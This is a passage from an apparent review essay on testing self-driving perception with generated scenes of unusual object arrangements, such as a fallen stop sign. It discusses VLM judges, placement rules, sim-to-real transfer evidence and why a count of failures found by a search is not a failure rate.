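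| DreamForge | 2.20 | 2.04 | 2.30 |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 2.26 | 2.72 | 2.38 |
| OpenDWM | 2.21 | 2.76 | 2.31 |
| DiST-4D | 2.32 | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| X-Scene | 2.08 | 2.22 | 2.29 |

All the scores are very low, whereas CoLT-Drive's edited photographs averaged more than 4 out of 5 after human review. OpenDWM drew the most convincing vehicles but had only the third-best physics score, so even among these models, a convincing appearance does not guarantee plausible physics. The ranking of the models is less reliable than the finding that they all scored low. Every model's median physics score was 2, the lowest score any model received, so the differences between the averages come from a minority of better videos.

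Liang and colleagues also tested consistency without raters. They reconstructed a 3D scene from each generated video and rendered it from the same camera positions. If a parked car changes shape from frame to frame, no single 3D scene fits all the frames, and the rendered images differ from the video. The error between the two was 0.140 for MagicDrive and 0.065 for OpenDWM.

Checking that an object keeps its shape and position is useful for unusual scenes because it doesn't depend on what normally happens on a road. A fallen sign can pass this check, but so can a sign that hovers steadily, so a separate check is still needed to confirm that objects are physically supported.

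Another measure in the same benchmark is less suitable. It scores each object by how confidently classifiers trained on real pictures identify it as a vehicle or pedestrian. Alcorn and colleagues found that classifiers often fail on objects in unusual poses, so an overturned truck would probably score badly however well the generator drew it.

### Judges that confuse rare with impossible

Each human rating in *WorldLens* took about two minutes, and the whole set took more than 930 hours. To save time, researchers use VLMs as judges, but the evidence that these judges agree with people is limited.

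Liang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM on their 26,808 human ratings. The model outputs a score and a short reason. They report, with examples, that its scores align strongly with human ones on videos from a generator it had not seen in training. The survey by Song and colleagues includes a less favourable result for GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model, which agreed with people about 70% of the time on three evaluation tasks. Those tasks seem to have involved written answers about driving scenes, so the figure may not apply to judging images.

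In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), two newer vision-language models rated 97 to 99% of unaltered road photographs as realistic, along with 80 to 84% of altered images. The high acceptance rate for ordinary photographs doesn't show whether the models would also accept a real photograph of something unusual, such as a fallen sign.

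A judge trained mostly on ordinary scenes may reject that photograph just because it has seen few like it. Many of the realism measures in the survey have the same problem because they compare generated scenes with recorded driving. More unusual scenes score as less realistic, even if they obey every physical law.

Filtering with a judge like this could remove most of the unusual scenes a researcher wants, along with most of the impossible ones. Suppose the researcher requests 100 pictures of a fallen stop sign. The generator draws 40 correctly, puts the sign upright on a pole in another 40, and draws 20 impossible scenes. If the judge keeps 12 of the fallen signs, 38 of the upright ones and 2 of the impossible scenes, 73% of the remaining pictures show an ordinary upright sign.

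Researchers can ask the judge separately whether a scene could exist under ordinary physics and how often a driver would see it. They then discard only the scenes that the judge considers physically impossible, and use the second answer to measure rarity. The prompt can also state the intended arrangement and its cause, such as a sign that a truck has knocked down, so that the judge doesn't treat the arrangement as an error.

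The judge in *WorldLens* already rates one quality at a time, with written instructions for each. But the instructions for behavioural safety put collisions, which are dangerous but physically possible, in the same lowest category as teleportation. Filtering test scenes by the safety score would therefore remove many of the collisions.

Some evidence that it helps to ask about physics and position separately comes from advertising images. In *VIGIL*, Wojciechowicz, Łubniewska and colleagues (2026) used a Google model to place products, including cars, in new backgrounds. People labelled the errors in 1,269 images and found physical errors, such as wrong shadows or scale, in 330 and errors in position or in following instructions in 402. A VLM then checked physics separately from position, and compared each object's position with the prompt rather than with where the object usually appears.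 If a prompt requested a fallen sign on the road, such a check would look for the sign there.

The complete system had the best average score across five error types among the open-source detectors in the comparison. This result supports dividing the task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of asking about physics separately. The images also weren't designed to distinguish rare arrangements from impossible ones.

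The indoor study suggests that this separation is difficult. When Nachmias and colleagues had their models name the type of change, or say that nothing was wrong, accuracy was between 32 and 64%, compared with 14% for guessing. Every model misclassified at least half of the plausible rooms. Human raters also found it harder to name a problem than to notice one. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so current VLMs may do better.

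Researchers could measure the bias directly with four versions of one scene:

| | Ordinary arrangement | Rare arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | The sign stands upright on its pole | The sign lies in the lane |
| Impossible | The upright sign and pole hover 30 cm above the sidewalk | The fallen sign hovers 30 cm above the lane |

A good judge of physics accepts both scenes in the first row and rejects both in the second. If it accepts 98% of the upright signs but only 60% of the fallen ones, rarity lowers its acceptance rate by 38 percentage points. Using real photographs in the first row would rule out drawing errors as the reason for a rejection.

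### Should test scenes follow placement rules?

Even a perfect physics check would not determine which physically possible scenes belong in a test. TrashFuzz accepts only layouts that follow official guidance on where objects may stand, while *ClimaOoD* deliberately puts objects in the road.

When scenes must comply with the rules, a developer can't dismiss a failure near a bin as the result of an unfair scene, and a car may pass many legally placed bins in a day. Written rules are also easy for a program to check, and they keep the search from filling the road with so many obstacles that no car could get through. Song and colleagues report a related problem, in which some generated traffic scenes ended in collisions that weren't the tested car's fault. Such collisions reveal little about the car's driving.

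However, many hazards exist because something has broken a rule. Liu and colleagues list fallen cargo among the unexpected dangers that a car has to respond to reliably. No placement guide permits a ladder or a stop sign in the middle of a lane, so a test set that followed such guides would leave out these scenes no matter how often they occurred. Song and colleagues cite a safety standard for automated driving under which testing should cover all relevant scenarios, especially hazardous ones.

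The case is stronger for allowing scenes that break placement rules, provided they are physically possible and have a believable cause. The rules are still useful for tests of everyday driving, where the main concern is a car stopping needlessly beside a bin. A more direct way to avoid unfair scenes, used in two of the surveyed studies, is to check whether a plausible driving solution exists, meaning a manoeuvre that would get the car through safely. A fallen sign with a free lane beside it passes this check even though it breaks the placement rules. A layout can also follow every rule and still fail, for example if a legally parked truck hides a pedestrian until the car is too close to stop.

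## Whether failures in generated scenes carry over to real roads

A generated scene can obey physics, leave the car a safe way through, and still cause a failure that would never happen on a road. Suppose that a detector misses a fallen stop sign in a generated image. To conclude that this detector is a danger on real roads, one needs five premises:

1. The detector failed on the scene. The label is right, and the detector misses the sign again when researchers repeat the test.
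2. The sign's pose caused the miss, not the artificial look of the image.
3. The detector would also miss a real fallen sign seen through real sensors.
4. The miss would change how the car drives.
5. Cars come across such signs often enough for the failure to matter.

If each of the first four premises has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is only about 41% (0.8⁴).

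The first premise is the easiest to check, but it can't be taken for granted. For several of the networks that Woodlief and colleagues tested, half or more of the large drops in accuracy came from impossible pictures.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of how simulated tests differ from real ones. In its terms, a simulated failure that does not recur in reality is a false alarm. The opposite error is false confidence, where a car passes in simulation but fails on the road. The five premises protect only against false alarms, so a car that passes every generated scene could still fail in real versions of those scenes.

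### Separating the arrangement from the artificial look

To test the second premise, researchers need real and generated images of both usual and unusual scenes. The numbers below are invented and give the share of stop signs that a detector finds.

| | Sign upright | Sign lying in the lane | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0.95 | 0.80 | 15 points |
| Generated images | 0.90 | 0.70 | 20 points |

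The generated test overstates the drop by 5 points. Comparing the generated fallen signs (0.70) with ordinary real photographs (0.95) would overstate it more, giving a drop of 25 points. Of these, 15 come from the sign's pose, 5 come from the artificial look, and the other 5 arise because the artificial look does more harm when the sign is also in a strange pose.

Whether the generated test exaggerates the effect also depends on the measure. The share of missed signs rises from 5% to 20% in real images and from 10% to 30% in generated ones. The generated test therefore overstates the increase in percentage points (20 rather than 15) but understates the relative increase (a factor of three rather than four). Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results.

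Small samples are another problem. With 200 independent images in each group, the 5-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With about 800 images per group, the standard error would fall to about 2.5 points, and a difference of that size would be harder to attribute to chance.

Most studies with matched control scenes include only generated versions of the unusual scene and its control. Testing whether failures carry over also requires real versions of both, and the real unusual scene, such as a fallen sign, is the hardest of the four to obtain. Photographs of chance encounters lack matched controls, so researchers could stage both scenes on a closed road and then rebuild them in the generator. All four versions should show the same street, because synthetic and real images differ in more than rendering. *Domain generalization and synthetic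 data in object detection* (2026), which is about training detectors, lists sensor characteristics, background complexity and scene composition as other differences.

For objects with unusual companions, Gairola and colleagues report results on typical and atypical scenes in both photographs and generated images, though the real and generated images show different scenes. The gap between typical and atypical scenes was about four times as large in generated images as in photographs for the classifier DINOv3, but about a third smaller for the detector Co-DINO. Generated images exaggerated the problem for one model and understated it for the other, which is a reason not to subtract a fixed correction.

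*SENSE-VAD* (2026), a set of driving videos, comes close to the four-cell design. Its anomalies are familiar road users in unusual relations, such as a child running away from a guardian. The simulated anomalies have matched normal versions, and the set also contains four staged real anomalies and two normal real clips. However, the published scores combine real and simulated footage. Even separate scores would be of little use, because the best of 11 methods scored 57.2%, where 50% is guessing, and four real anomalies are too few for a comparison.

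There seems to be no published study that fills all four cells with matched driving scenes of familiar objects in unusual arrangements.

### The same tests in simulation and on a physical car

The most detailed evidence on the third premise comes from tests of a model car in a laboratory. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) gave the car a camera and a depth sensor and built a copy of the car and its track in a simulator. They tested two driving systems. One is a neural network, trained on about 180,000 real samples, that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The other is a modular system that finds obstacles in the depth data and plans a path around them.

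Each system drove in up to four set-ups: a full simulation, the real car with simulated sensor data, the real car with simulated objects merged into its real sensor data (mixed reality), and the real car with real obstacles. The table shows the number of failed runs, in which the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

| Test | System | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully real |
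|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straights | Both | 0 of 5 each | 0 of 5 each | 0 of 5 each | 0 of 5 each |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Camera network | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| A different room | Camera network | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A different room | Modular | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

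On the bend, the simulator showed failures for one system that did not occur in reality and missed real failures by the other. The camera network performed better in reality than in simulation in one room, and worse in the other. So a rule such as "simulation is stricter than reality" would not have held even for this one small car.

Differences in how the simulated car moves don't explain the false alarms. The simulated car's left-turn radius was 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m. Putting the real car in the loop removed that difference, but the camera network still failed all five runs. With real camera images and simulated objects, it failed none. The network had trained only on real images, so the simulator's images were probably outside its training distribution.

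Mixed reality, like the edited photographs described earlier, puts an artificial object in a real scene, so its close match with the fully real runs is encouraging for edited photographs. But the obstacles were ordinary, the tests took place indoors, and each set-up had only three runs. If two set-ups were equally difficult and three of their six runs failed, all three failures would fall in the same set-up one time in ten by chance.

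The modular system failed in four of eight real runs, so one attempt on a test track isn't enough. A car that fails half the time will pass four runs in a row one time in 16.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports similar problems from practitioners at several companies. They said that evidence from simulation doesn't always transfer to deployed vehicles, and that a simulator good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception. That is a problem for this field, where the expected failure is often in perception.

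Other studies compare results across many images or models instead of repeating single tests. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found that models' performance on artificially degraded images correlated very strongly with their performance on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in bad weather and at night. In CoLT-Drive, Tang and colleagues found that models ranked in nearly the same order on edited and real pictures (rank correlation 0.93). This supports using edited pictures to choose between models, but it gives little information about the size of a failure, because the ranking would be the same if every model did 20 points worse on edited pictures than on real ones.

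None of these comparisons repeats the same unusual arrangement in simulation and on a real road. There seems to be no published study that tests a car on both a simulated fallen stop sign and a real one. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that results from Fail2Drive's paired CARLA routes transfer directly to real roads.

Song and colleagues note that European approval rules require manufacturers to validate their simulation tools. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues describes United Nations guidelines recommending that testers justify any conclusion that goes beyond the validated scenarios. Unusual arrangements will nearly always fall outside those scenarios, because engineers usually validate a simulator on scenes they can easily record.

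### Repainting the simulator with diffusion models

Diffusion models, the kind of image generator used for inpainting, can also change the artificial look of a simulator. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, used them mainly to add weather and backgrounds that the simulator lacked. Their best method works as follows:

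1. The diffusion model repaints everything in the simulator's image except the road.
2. A segmentation model compares the road's shape before and after, and the program discards images in which it has changed too much.
3. A faster network learns to imitate the results, because the diffusion model takes seconds per image. This network repaints the camera view while the car drives.

The car still moves according to the simulator's physics when the scenes are repainted. In 108 simulated drives, four lane-keeping systems failed 600 times, 20 times as often as under the simulator's own conditions. Repainting added only 2% to the running time. In CARLA, the method revealed 25 red-light violations and three collisions that earlier tests had not.

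A higher number of failures doesn't show that the generated scenes are closer to real roads. A repainted street may cause failures because it looks like a real one or because it looks like nothing the car has seen, and we can't tell which from the count of 600 failures. Repeating some of the failed drives on a real road in similar weather would help distinguish the two causes.

The method also needs a change before it can help with unusual arrangements. It protects only pixels labelled as road, so the diffusion model would probably paint over a fallen stop sign. The check in the second step covers only the road's shape and might not detect that the sign is gone. Researchers would have to protect the sign's pixels as well and check that the sign still lies flat.

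### From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

A model-level test measures a detector or other network alone, usually on stored images, while a system-level test measures what the whole car does. The fourth premise fails if the detector makes an error but the car still drives safely.

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) cites earlier studies in which a driving network's average prediction error was a poor guide to its performance in the field. Small errors may cancel out, or they may accumulate until the car leaves the road.

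*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) shows that perception outputs with deliberately chosen errors can score highly on common measures of detection and still make the car break driving rules. This can happen partly because the measures average over many objects. A detector that misses only the pedestrian in front of the car, out of 1,000 road users, still has a recall of 99.9%.

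Perception errors that cause no collision are also common, and *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) repeats the point from earlier work that not every error leads to one. For example, a car that fails to detect a fallen sign in the next lane still drives correctly.

The model-car experiment shows how to test whether a perception error matters. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, its failures on the real bend fell from four in eight runs to none. The obstacles and the planner were the same, so the failures came from perception. They had not appeared in simulation because the simulated depth data were too clean.

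The same substitution would work for the fallen sign. Researchers would run the car once with the detector's own output and once with a correct object list, then compare the paths. For the billboard, the correct list has to record that the stop sign is a picture. If it contains only "stop sign", the car brakes both times, and the test wrongly indicates that the perception system was not at fault. Systems that map sensor data directly to steering have no object list to replace, so researchers can only compare the car's behaviour with and without the unusual feature.

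Few studies trace a perception error through to its effect on the car. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues sorts measurements into four families: sensors and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies used more than one family and three used all four, and even those three may not have traced how one error led to the next. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also criticises tests that insert objects into camera and LiDAR data for measuring detection accuracy but not the effect on the car.

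System-level tests can have the opposite gap. According to the review, the virtual tests of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, may use idealised perception. A car can pass such a test even if its detector would miss the fallen sign.

### Why a search result is not a failure rate

The fifth premise is about two numbers:

failures per km = encounters per km × chance of failure in an encounter

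If a car meets a certain scene once in 10 million km and fails half the time, it has one failure per 20 million km. A fleet that drives 100 million km a year would have five such failures. The table shows how much the result depends on how often the car meets the scene and how often it fails. All the numbers are invented.

| The car meets the scene | Chance of failure | One failure per |
|---|---|---|
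| Once in 10 million km | 50% | 20 million km |
| Once in 10 million km | 1% | 1 billion km |
| Once in 100,000 km | 50% | 200,000 km |

Suppose a search program finds 30 layouts in which the car fails. This doesn't establish how often the car would fail on real roads. Because the program looks for failures, the share of the layouts it tries that fail reflects how well it searches, not how the car does in a typical encounter. The 30 layouts may also be nearly identical, with a bin moved a few centimetres each time. The program also doesn't record how often any of them occurs on a street. TrashFuzz's count of violations has the same limits.

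To estimate the failure rate on real roads, researchers need to draw scenes with known probabilities. If a generator produces fallen signs 1,000 times as often as they occur on the road, each failure on a fallen sign should count as a thousandth of a failure. But researchers don't know how often fallen signs really occur, so they can't make this correction.

A fleet would have to drive about 30 million km without meeting a fallen sign to show, with 95% confidence, that cars meet one less than once every 10 million km. Companies with large archives could instead search their recordings for fallen signs, including those their cars handled well. They shouldn't use the detector under test for this search, because the count would leave out the signs it tends to miss.

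*MTBF Model for AVs* proposes a model that estimates how often the whole vehicle fails, as a mean time between failures (MTBF), from its perception errors, the conditions in which it is meant to operate and the traffic situations it meets there. For unusual arrangements of objects, the perception errors could be measured in generated tests, but the frequency of the situations would still have to come from real roads.

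### What a test can do without a rate

Many engineers would reply that they don't need a rate, because they run the test to find defects and fix them. This is a good reply, supported by the distinction Lambertenghi and colleagues draw between evidence for finding failures and evidence for estimating operational risk. A rare scene can also reveal a defect with wider effects. For example, TransFuser++'s reliance on the warning sign at a construction site could matter at any obstruction.

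With this reply, the argument no longer needs the fifth premise for this purpose, but it still needs the second, third and fourth. If a detector misses signs only when they are rendered, it has no fault to fix for real roads, and a repair may only adapt it to the simulator's graphics.

Fixing one failure can cause another. Suppose that engineers make the car less willing to brake for pictured stop signs. This prevents one needless stop per 20 million km, but the car now ignores a crossing guard's sign once in 50 million km. To decide whether the change is worthwhile, the engineers need both rates and a judgement of how much worse the second error is. A list of repaired defects also can't show that a car is safe enough to drive without a human. Thirty repairs could remove most of its failures or hardly any, depending on how often those 30 scenes occur on real roads and how many other failures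 the search missed.
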